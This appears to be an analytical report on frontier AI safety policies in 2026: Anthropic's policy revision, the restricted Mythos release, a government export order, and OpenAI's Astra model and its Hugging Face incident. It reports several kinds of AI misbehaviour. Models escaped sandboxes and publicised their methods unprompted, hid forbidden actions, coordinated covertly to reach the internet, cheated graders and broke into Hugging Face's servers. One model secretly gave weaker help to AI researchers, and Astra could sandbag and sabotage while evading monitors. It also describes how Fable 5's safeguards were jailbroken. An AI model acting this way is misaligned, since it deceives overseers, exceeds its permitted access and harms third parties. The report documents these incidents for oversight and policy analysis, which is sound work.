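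Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. But he pointed out that the company had always reserved the right to revise its policy, and that a voluntary pause was not one of his main goals when he helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023. He asked for specific examples of who had promised what and who had relied on it. A commenter objected that Amodei stood to profit greatly from Anthropic's stock market listing, as did Karnofsky through his marriage.

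The competitor clause is only a partial defence. To use it, Anthropic would have needed a dangerous rival and would have had to acknowledge the danger publicly. It amended the policy instead, which required only the board's approval after consultation with the Trust. Karnofsky says he preferred this because he expected that if Anthropic announced that the clause applied, the public would ignore it and other developers would learn that they could drop commitments that became inconvenient. He also says the revision took about a year of effort, so the company could not change its rules on a whim.

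However, no model had triggered the pause, so Anthropic did not break its rules by training one. It withdrew the promise before keeping it became difficult. That distinction matters little to people who had relied on the promise, because they wanted a rule that would hold even when Anthropic's leaders no longer liked it. Some people had never expected it to hold. In remarks quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI developers, wrote that he had been right to call the policy empty, and a reader asked where he had done so beforehand.

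Williams and Freund were critical of the withdrawal at first but became more favourable. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They compare three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception, or drop it and explain why. Anthropic could also have kept the promise and let an outside body decide when the exception applied. Williams and Freund suggest smaller additions, such as minimum staffing for safety goals and board approval before the release of very capable models. They also worry that other developers will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports.

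Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, and that a report admitting to unacceptable risk while defending a release would not get the same reaction. Karnofsky instead expects that in the current political climate, pausing alone would make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" and help its rivals recruit staff and raise money. He still thinks it could be right in some future circumstances, which he has described in an unpublished document.

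## Claude Mythos: restricted access and a government order, April to July 2026

On 7 April 2026, six weeks after withdrawing its commitment to pause, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and offered it only to selected organisations, mostly ones that build or maintain important software. Its policy would have let it release the finished model more widely. In the system card, the technical report it publishes with each major model, Anthropic attributes the restriction largely to the model's skill at cyberattacks. It adds in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

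### What the model could do

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos Preview could discover unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and could write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to attack. They attribute this skill to general improvements in programming, reasoning and working without help, rather than to specific training in attacking software. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The thousand runs that found it cost less than $20,000. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit overnight and had a working one by morning.

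The table compares Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model until then.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Known flaws reproduced from a short description (1,507 tasks) | 67% | 83% |
| Working exploits against the Firefox 147 browser's JavaScript engine | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 in 250 attempts |
| Programs hijacked completely, from about 7,000 starting points in open-source software | 0 | 10 |

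The Firefox result is less alarming than it looks because the testers left out the sandbox that normally contains a compromised browser. Nearly every successful attack also relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla had already fixed in the next version. When the testers removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models.

An early version of Claude Mythos was the first leading model to complete a simulated attack on a company network that outside testers estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. The simulation had no active defenders, so the testers concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly protected networks from start to finish. It failed in a simulated industrial control system, and it found no new way out of a well-configured sandbox with current security updates. The testers limited how much text the model could use, and its performance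 was still improving when it reached the limit.

OpenAI would very probably have rated such a model High in cybersecurity, since its definition of High covers automated attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The flaws in every major operating system would also have been a reason to consider a Critical rating. Anthropic's framework no longer covered cyber operations.

### A voluntary decision

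Anthropic judged Mythos Preview against its existing thresholds and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. It was less sure that Mythos Preview fell short of the AI research threshold than it had been with any earlier model. It expected the risk from novel weapons to stay low even if it released the model to everyone.

The removal of cyber operations in February probably did not affect the decision, because even the previous version would not have required Anthropic to restrict the model. The company acted on a danger for which neither version required restrictions, so it could have released the model without violating either version.

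The policy did require Anthropic to publish a discussion of how a much more capable model changed its assessment of risk. Anthropic published one on 7 April, after several launch partners had already been using the model for weeks. *Anthropic did not publish a risk discussion of Mythos*, a post on LessWrong, argues that this was too late. Anthropic treated the April announcement as a public deployment even though only selected organisations had access, so the post argues that there is no principled reason to exclude the partners' earlier access. That seems right, because otherwise a developer could let partners use a dangerous model for as long as it liked before having to explain the risks.

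Staff had been using an early version even longer, since 24 February, the day Anthropic adopted its new policy. Before giving them access, the company spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage its internal systems, which it had never done before. The review did not catch everything. In a later test, the simulated user told an early version to break out of an isolated computer and contact a researcher. The model succeeded, then posted details of its method on obscure public websites without being told to. It did not reach its own weights. Earlier versions had hidden forbidden actions in rare instances, but Anthropic reports no clear case of the final version doing so. The decision to keep the model from the public came after six weeks of internal use, and it did not reduce the risk of such incidents inside the company.

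### Who got access

Anthropic called its access programme Project Glasswing. The eleven launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software could use the model to search their own code and open-source code for flaws. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced (*Project Glasswing*, 2026).

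The terms limited partners to cybersecurity work. Anthropic monitored partners for misuse but did not block suspicious requests, because a defender testing a system often makes the same requests as an attacker. Preventing misuse therefore depended mainly on which partners Anthropic chose.

By the end of April, Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, for a total of roughly 120. The White House objected, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. On 2 June, after several weeks of work with the government and others, Anthropic announced that it would add about 150 organisations. The government was already influencing who could use the model, though it had not issued any order.

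### Safety, chips, cost or publicity

Anthropic had commercial reasons to publicise its decision to withhold the model. AInauten's *‘Too powerful for the public’* reports that sceptics saw the announcement as hype to attract investment. By June a funding round had valued the company at $965 billion, and it had filed confidentially to list its shares.

But others could check much of what Anthropic announced. The makers of OpenBSD, the Linux kernel and the video software FFmpeg fixed flaws that the model had found. For many flaws that were still unfixed, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that will let others verify later that the company had the details in April. Security contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them. The danger was real, even if the company got publicity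 from it. Google was also among the launch partners, which counts against the idea that Anthropic was mainly trying to keep the model away from competitors.

A shortage of chips is harder to rule out. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reports Anthropic's reply that "Compute is not a constraint", but the company was answering a question about adding several dozen organisations. A developer can have enough chips for those and far too few for the public. Cost may also have mattered. When Anthropic released the successor models in June, it charged $10 and $50 per million tokens, 60% less than for Mythos Preview. If the lower price reflects lower running costs, Mythos Preview may have been too expensive to offer widely.

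The June release is a better test. Anthropic sold one new model in two forms at the same price. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had filters against dangerous requests, while only vetted partners could use Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer filters. A shortage of chips can't explain the difference in access, since both forms run the same model. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company released Fable 5 then because it was more confident in its safeguards. Her explanation matches the plan Anthropic published in April, which was to keep Mythos Preview restricted and offer models of similar ability once it had better protections.

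*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the model's ability to build complete attacks as one of Anthropic's main reasons for the careful release. Safety is therefore the best explanation for the limits on cyber abilities. Cost or chip supply may also help explain why ordinary customers had to wait nine weeks for the model's other abilities.

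### What the restriction bought

Glasswing was meant to let defenders fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. In eight weeks, the first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). But fixing flaws was slow. In April, Carlini and colleagues wrote that software makers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws Anthropic had found.

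Anthropic's disclosure rules show roughly how much time defenders might need. After reporting a flaw to a software maker, Anthropic waits up to 135 days before publishing the details. For a flaw reported on 7 April, that period ended on 20 August. Users then have to install the fix, which takes about nine weeks in the model by Landolt and colleagues.

It is hard to say when attackers could first have used a rival model as good as Mythos Preview. On 30 June, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 was better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. This was Anthropic's assessment of its own product, and Mythos 5 was an improvement on Mythos Preview, so a rival could have matched Mythos Preview by then. On 1 September, 21 weeks after the Glasswing announcement, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model had crossed the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. This was also a company's own finding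 and not a direct comparison with Mythos Preview, but it makes a head start of much more than five months unlikely.

Five months would be close to the 24 weeks that Landolt and colleagues calculated as the best delay. The head start could have been shorter, particularly if a developer published the weights of a comparable model. It would also have ended early if attackers could easily get past the filters on Fable 5, because the public had been able to use the underlying model since June.

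### A public version with filters

In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on these cyber safeguards. The main safeguards were classifiers. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that an attacker who got slightly past them would get answers only to those requests and not to more dangerous ones. When a classifier blocked a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 usually answered it. Early data reported by Fortune showed that at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable 5.

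US and British government testers, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic warned at launch that people would find narrower jailbreaks and would probably find a universal one eventually.

Anthropic also built in a restriction unrelated to hacking. If a user seemed to be developing advanced language models, the model would give less effective help without telling them. Researchers protested, and within two days Anthropic apologised and agreed to make the limit visible (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). Such a limit might slow dangerous progress elsewhere, but it would also handicap Anthropic's competitors, and hiding it made the safety explanation harder to believe.

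### The order of 12 June

Fable 5 had been public for three days when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep both new models from all foreign nationals. The order arrived by letter at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and took effect immediately. It applied to foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

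The government based the order on export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods abroad. US rules also treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the country as a "deemed export", so the order could apply to foreign nationals in California.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that the government did not publish the order. Most of what is known about the reasons for it therefore comes from Anthropic. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objects that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Officials had told the company that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

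Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had written the report that led to the order. They had bypassed the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to demonstrate how an attacker could use one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company repeated the exercise with other models. Kimi K2.7, a model with published weights, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had reached only the buffer of low-risk requests and not unlocked any ability special to Mythos.

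This is good evidence that the answers in the report were harmless, but weaker evidence that the bypass itself was harmless, because a technique that first produces something trivial may later produce something worse, and the model behind Fable 5's filters was much stronger than Haiku. Anthropic also says that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

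The order was also badly designed for the danger it was supposed to address. It would have left an American criminal free to use Fable 5. It also cut foreign partners off from Mythos 5. A bypass of Fable 5's filters didn't justify this, because those partners were already allowed to use Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards for cyber defence.

Some observers suspected a political motive. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for all lawful purposes without exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, told his followers he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security, according to *Anthropic disables Fable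 and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026).

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a public explanation only when access returned. In a post quoted by Bove (2026), he wrote that the government had spent the time working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. "Alignment" could refer to safety or to the company's relations with the administration. Part of the settlement was a technical fix, which suggests that officials did have a security concern, but the company's relations with the administration could also have been a motive.

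### How access returned

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anyone | Vetted partners |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | The government approves a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anyone | US organisations, with talks continuing about other partners |

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupted harmless programming work more often than before. According to DW, Lutnick wrote a letter linking the end of the restrictions to promises by Anthropic, including one to look for security risks and deal with them. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that the letter removed the licence requirement even for users who were foreign nationals inside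 the United States.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly and set aside computing power for government research. Some of this continued work that had begun before the dispute. Anthropic described its commitments as a partnership, but it was negotiating while its two best models were offline.

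### Voluntary review before release

The Commerce order was more surprising because the White House had just chosen a voluntary approach. On 2 June, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a system for reviewing models with advanced cyber abilities. Commerce acted before that deadline, so the system did not yet have to be in place.

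The order sets out these steps:

1. Government agencies develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cybersecurity.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it gives the model to other trusted partners.
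5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days come before restricted access, not just public release. If the developer had followed this procedure with Mythos Preview, officials would have seen the model up to a month before the Glasswing partners and helped choose those partners. The order doesn't give the government power to block a model, and it sets no minimum safeguards for release.

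An earlier draft of the executive order allowed 90 days. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that some in the industry had wanted only 14. The White House postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May because of worries about American competitiveness, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

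The section on review also states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing AI models. Ten days later, Commerce in effect required one for foreign users of two models. The executive order's disclaimer covers only that section, so existing powers such as export control still applied. A developer could therefore follow the voluntary procedure and still receive an order like the one Anthropic received.

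Anthropic had argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a law with clear procedures and technical standards. It objected that if every bypass of this kind led to a recall, no leading developer could release a new model. After the dispute, it began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scale is based on how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could obtain it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same things.

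### Whether such orders encourage restraint

The threat of a recall gives a developer some reason to restrict a model at launch. The government let Anthropic supply Mythos Preview to selected organisations for two months, and issued its order only after a public release. A company that starts with vetted users can choose them gradually and avoid suddenly cutting off millions of customers.

But the order also covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic had already restricted. If a recall would cost a company five times as much as restricting the model first, restriction saves money only if it lowers the chance of a recall by more than 20 percentage points. The reduction may be much smaller if an order is likely to cover the restricted version too, or if officials act for reasons unrelated to safety. Restricted access did help Anthropic recover a little sooner, since some of its American partners got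 Mythos 5 back five days before the public got Fable 5.

A company that restricts a model has to explain why, and the explanation may attract the government's attention. The security researcher Peter Girnus said that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word". That risk could make developers less candid. They might test less thoroughly, blame a restriction on a shortage of chips, or refuse access to outsiders who could find embarrassing flaws. Anthropic instead opened a new channel for researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable 5, but it was under close scrutiny at the time.

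Whether the same rule applies to every company matters a great deal. In the harshest version of the release game described earlier, releasing alone was worth 5 and joint restraint 4. If releasing brought a 50% chance of an order that reduced that payoff by 4, releasing alone would be worth 3, less than joint restraint, so a company that trusted its rival to hold back would also hold back. An order against a single company doesn't have this effect on its rivals. GPT-5.5 stayed on the market throughout, even though it could find the flaws in the Amazon report.

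Companies can also prepare for such orders without restricting their models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. If Anthropic had had such checks in June, it could have kept serving its American customers. A developer that can easily comply with an order has less reason to hold a model back to avoid one.

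Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* argues that a clash between Anthropic and the government was inevitable, because a later model would justify drastic action even if this one did not. If that is right, developers should expect more orders and have good reason to show officials their models early. Under the June system, they may have to ask officials whether a model qualifies, since the tests that decide this are classified. But consulting officials does not guarantee that a developer will avoid an order. Anthropic received one even though it had worked with the US government to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

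## OpenAI slows and then releases Astra, August and September 2026

Two months after the Commerce order against Anthropic, OpenAI told the Trump administration that it would delay its Astra model. It did so voluntarily, a White House official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI had rated no earlier model above High.

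OpenAI released Astra 27 days later. It had stopped some of its training in the meantime, though partly because other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–12 July | OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI detects the activity, links it to the break-in and discloses its part |
| Between 19 July and 18 August | OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks |
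| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and pauses Astra work that lacks new security controls |
| 18 August | OpenAI discloses the two-week pause; its largest planned training run is still on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large reinforcement learning run |
| 1 September | OpenAI concludes that Astra is Critical |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra |

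### The Hugging Face incident

The break-in began with habits that OpenAI's models had developed in training. In May, agents that should have worked separately started leaving notes for one another in an internal service that supplies software packages, and they found a way to reach the internet through it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal team noticed some of this late that month. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked out the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, but those leading the repair did not realise what the agents had been using it for, and cybersecurity tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

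The tests came from ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents that were stuck looked for solutions elsewhere, and some broke into Hugging Face's servers and obtained passwords and a limited amount of private data. Most agents had already got the correct answer by cheating, but they kept going because they thought the grader would also check their method, which it did not.

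Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's security alert. OpenAI already had monitors that read the reasoning a model writes down as it works, but it had not applied them to these tests. It later found its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what to look for when it ran this check.

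An internal research model caused most of the damage, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, also took part. Astra was not involved. In updates to its first account of the incident, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had never intended to release the research model and had since deactivated and encrypted it.

The research model may have been close to Critical, since it had found unknown flaws and used them against two companies without anyone asking it to. The case is not clear, because the definition of Critical requires well-defended targets, which Hugging Face may not have been, and because the agents helped one another. OpenAI gave no rating for the model in either of its two public accounts, even though the Preparedness Framework also covers internal agents that substantially advance what AI can do. A developer that concentrates on the models it plans to sell could cross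 a threshold with an internal model.

The framework also requires OpenAI to protect against misbehaviour by the model itself when the company uses a High cyber model internally on a large scale. It is debatable whether a batch of tests counts as large-scale use. If it does, the July tests fell short of a rule that OpenAI already had.

### What the incident stopped and what the threshold stopped

OpenAI attributes some of its measures to the incident and others to the finding about Astra.

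| Measure | Main cause | Basis in the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in research runs where models could run code or use tools with internet access | Incident | None that OpenAI cites |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | Incident | None that OpenAI cites |
| Monitoring of all training and tests that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Incident | Similar to the safeguards suggested for High models |
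| Strictest isolation for Astra, with encryption of its weights | Threshold | Extra safeguards during development |
| Pause in Astra work that did not yet meet those controls | Threshold | Extra safeguards during development |
| Monitoring of Astra whenever it uses tools, including in everyday internal use | Threshold | Extra safeguards during development |
| Longer hold on the largest training runs | Both | OpenAI does not separate the causes |

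OpenAI's public statements about the two-week pause are not fully consistent. On 18 August it told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Two weeks later, it wrote that it had paused certain training, including some for Astra, after the Hugging Face incident to harden its training systems. The later statement deserves more weight because it gives a specific purpose for the pause. The earlier one may have referred to all the new safeguards, some of which followed from the Astra finding.

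OpenAI has not published the dates of the pause. If it began by 24 July, it ended before the company announced its doubts about Astra, so the threshold can't have caused it. If it began later, the two causes overlapped.

The monitoring starts with detectors that use little compute. They check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute and read the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff should then pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Up to an hour could therefore pass before anyone stops the model. That would have been fast enough in July, when the agents spent days on their attack, but a more capable model might need less time. By November, OpenAI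 had made the pause automatic for any research model that reached the internet.

### Whether OpenAI followed its own rule

The rule for a Critical model requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. From 7 August, OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that failed to meet its new controls and continued the rest, including smaller training runs.

OpenAI treated Astra like a model that it forecast would reach Critical, so it applied precautionary activation to the safeguards but not to the halt. The framework can support this, because the halt applies to models that have reached Critical, while models that OpenAI only forecasts will reach it need extra safeguards during development. If tests suggest that a model may already be Critical, the Safety Advisory Group can request deeper testing, but the framework does not specify whether the halt applies in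 the meantime.

Under the stricter interpretation, a company that cannot rule out a Critical rating should act as though the rating applies. OpenAI did find Astra Critical 25 days later, after gathering more evidence, and the model had probably met the definition for at least part of that time. Under this interpretation, OpenAI should have stopped all work on Astra until it had written down what a Critical model needs. But a complete stop would have prevented the small training runs and tests of the model that the company used to check its safeguards.

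By 1 September the halt clearly applied unless OpenAI had specified the safeguards. Its announcement that day described them in two parts:

- Safeguards must "robustly prevent" attackers from using Astra to exploit unknown flaws in well-defended critical systems or to attack such targets from start to finish.
- The model must meet a very high standard of alignment, and other safeguards must quickly detect and contain any seriously harmful action it takes on its own.

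This is a specification of a kind, but it doesn't define a passing result. The framework's appendix gives example safeguards and ways to test them only for High models. OpenAI published its description of what a Critical model needs in the same announcement in which it rated the first such model and declared its safeguards good enough for release. It had restarted the large training run four days earlier. OpenAI may well have settled the requirements internally before then, but outsiders could not compare them with what the company did.

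OpenAI had not planned to proceed this way. When it wrote the framework in April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the document again before any model reached Critical.

### The evidence that Astra was Critical

On 7 August, OpenAI wrote only that expert assessments and evaluations from the previous few days had led it to its conclusion the night before. It published no test results that day and released the evidence on 1 September.

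Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the training data might have contained some of the answers, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. All 20 had become public between June and August. Astra ran code of its choice much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and wrote far less text in the process. Astra also used two flaws that nobody had reported, which OpenAI was disclosing to the software's maintainers.

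The expert assessments are the most relevant evidence because the threshold concerns unknown flaws in well-defended systems. Experts tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, Astra found new flaws and combined them into an attack that, as soon as someone opened a file, escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to gain full control from an ordinary user account.

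This is strong evidence of an extraordinary ability, but it does not show that Astra fully met the definition. The first condition requires attacks on "many" critical systems, and OpenAI describes attacks on two, which it does not name. OpenAI's announcement also omits how many systems the experts tried, how often Astra failed and how much each attack cost. The second condition, which covers new strategies against well-defended targets, may fit Astra better, but OpenAI's explanation of the rating closely follows the first.

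Astra could also fail at hard tasks. It scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, although some of those exercises may have no solution. If the rating was wrong, OpenAI erred on the side of caution. It could have cited the word "many" to keep Astra at High, which would not have required the special safeguards for Critical development.

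### The evidence that Astra was safe to release

OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous leading model.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused forbidden cyber requests disguised as jailbreaks | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to break into surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task | 56% of tests | None |
| Tried to get round a reviewer that had blocked an action | More often than Astra | Never |
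| Received warnings for serious misbehaviour in about 54,000 simulated coding tasks | The baseline | About half as many |

On the jailbreak test, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 41% to 8.5%. This comparison probably overstates Astra's improvement. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI designed a similar set of prompts to defeat earlier models, so those models would naturally score lower. To check that Astra had learned more than how to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half of those prompts from an attacking model that it had not used in training.

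An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the model, ten attempts would have a 59% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and attackers would also have to get past OpenAI's classifiers and account monitoring. But because repeated attempts can raise the chance of success this much, OpenAI could not rely on refusals alone, even after such a large improvement.

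The test for break-ins was closer to what had gone wrong in July. OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and placed tempting targets around them, such as security systems that a model might attack to find the answer. Without the protections it has in normal use, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the targets in more than half of the tests. Astra never did, and it still solved some of the tasks legitimately.

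A model that misbehaves in none of 100 tests could still misbehave about 3% of the time, and at that rate a company that runs it tens of thousands of times would see hundreds of failures. OpenAI partly acknowledged this problem on 9 September, after the release, when it added to the system card that the absence of failures in its tests does not establish that Astra is reliable elsewhere. The coding simulation supports that warning, since serious misbehaviour there fell by half but did not disappear.

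The biggest weakness in the case for release is that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. According to OpenAI, Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI had found these abilities mainly by telling Astra to use them, and in OpenAI's alignment tests overall, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

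This affects both halves of a safety framework. Monitoring was OpenAI's backup if the model's alignment failed, and capability evaluations depend on the model trying. A LessWrong post, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, accepts most of OpenAI's main safety claims, including the Critical rating, but argues that some of Astra's apparently better behaviour might be a warning sign. A model that notices it is being tested could behave well for that reason. The published results can't rule this out, although the large drop in attempted break-ins is hard to dismiss entirely.

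OpenAI limited the remaining risk by restricting access. Anyone could use Astra for defensive work such as reviewing code, but the model blocked requests to create attacks. A small group of testers got the advanced cyber abilities first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to vetted defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. OpenAI also made the model more cautious with accounts the company considered risky. A second set of monitors watched for misbehaviour by Astra itself and could stop its work, including harmless work that looked suspicious.

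Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public for two months before it sold a filtered version of a similar model. OpenAI released its own filtered version only two days after it declared the underlying model Critical.

### What the precautions cost

OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the inference compute of the work it monitored. Inference compute is the computing used to run a model rather than train it. If monitored work made up half of the company's total compute, monitoring would add about 10% to that total. The 20% figure also varied a good deal between kinds of work.

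An OpenAI spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Customers are still affected when the monitors interrupt legitimate work, which OpenAI warned would happen more often at launch than it intended.

The delays to research may have been a greater loss. Staff moved from other work to security and alignment, and as of 18 August OpenAI had still not moved a significant number of Astra workloads to safer systems. It gave safety research priority in the move. The company described the costs as great but gave no figure in money, chips or lost weeks of progress, so outsiders cannot tell how much it gave up by slowing down, or compare that with what it would have given up in a longer pause.

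### Why OpenAI slowed down and why it stopped

The decision of 7 August is the strongest evidence that the framework worked. Astra had not harmed anyone, and OpenAI did not yet know that it was Critical, but the company announced its doubts the day after forming them, tightened security and stopped work that did not comply. In 2025 developers had mostly announced such precautions when they released a model, whereas these took effect almost four weeks before the release, while Astra was still in development, the stage at which the Critical threshold was meant to make a difference.

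The framework explains less of the lost training time. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) attributes the slowdown to a model's escape from its test environment, and OpenAI's account of 1 September supports this for the two-week pause. OpenAI would probably still have secured Astra without the escape, but it would have had less reason to stop training other models. The escape would have led it to pause training and monitor its tests more closely even if it had not made the finding about Astra.

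Sam Altman gave a broader explanation in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). He wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". Axios took this to mean that Astra was showing signs of misalignment. However, OpenAI later found in tests that Astra was better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that the concern was about the July models instead. By contrast, Anthropic said that week that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed its planned safeguards.

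Altman also described a judgement rather than a rule. Under the framework, OpenAI's leaders have the final say unless the board reverses their decision, and they also decided when the company was ready to restart the large training run. Their decision was not necessarily wrong, since OpenAI had improved Astra's behaviour and its own security and could point to tests of both. But OpenAI had not published a standard in advance for ending the slowdown, so outsiders cannot tell whether it ended because the safety work was finished or because the company no longer wanted to wait.

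The length of the delay is uncertain too. OpenAI had not announced a release date for Astra, so the 27 days between its first warning and the release may include weeks of testing it would have done anyway. OpenAI said it had delayed parts of both development and release, but did not say by how much.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it investigated. The isolation had failed again within three weeks of Astra's release, but this time OpenAI's own monitors detected the problem. OpenAI now seems to have been right to add monitoring in August but too confident in its new barriers.

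### The revision that has not appeared

On 18 August OpenAI promised to revise the Preparedness Framework to cover monitoring, alignment and security throughout training and release. No revised framework seems to have appeared by early December. OpenAI applied the April 2025 definition when it rated Astra on 1 September, and it still used the same categories in November. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI rated a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, Critical in cybersecurity and High in AI self-improvement.

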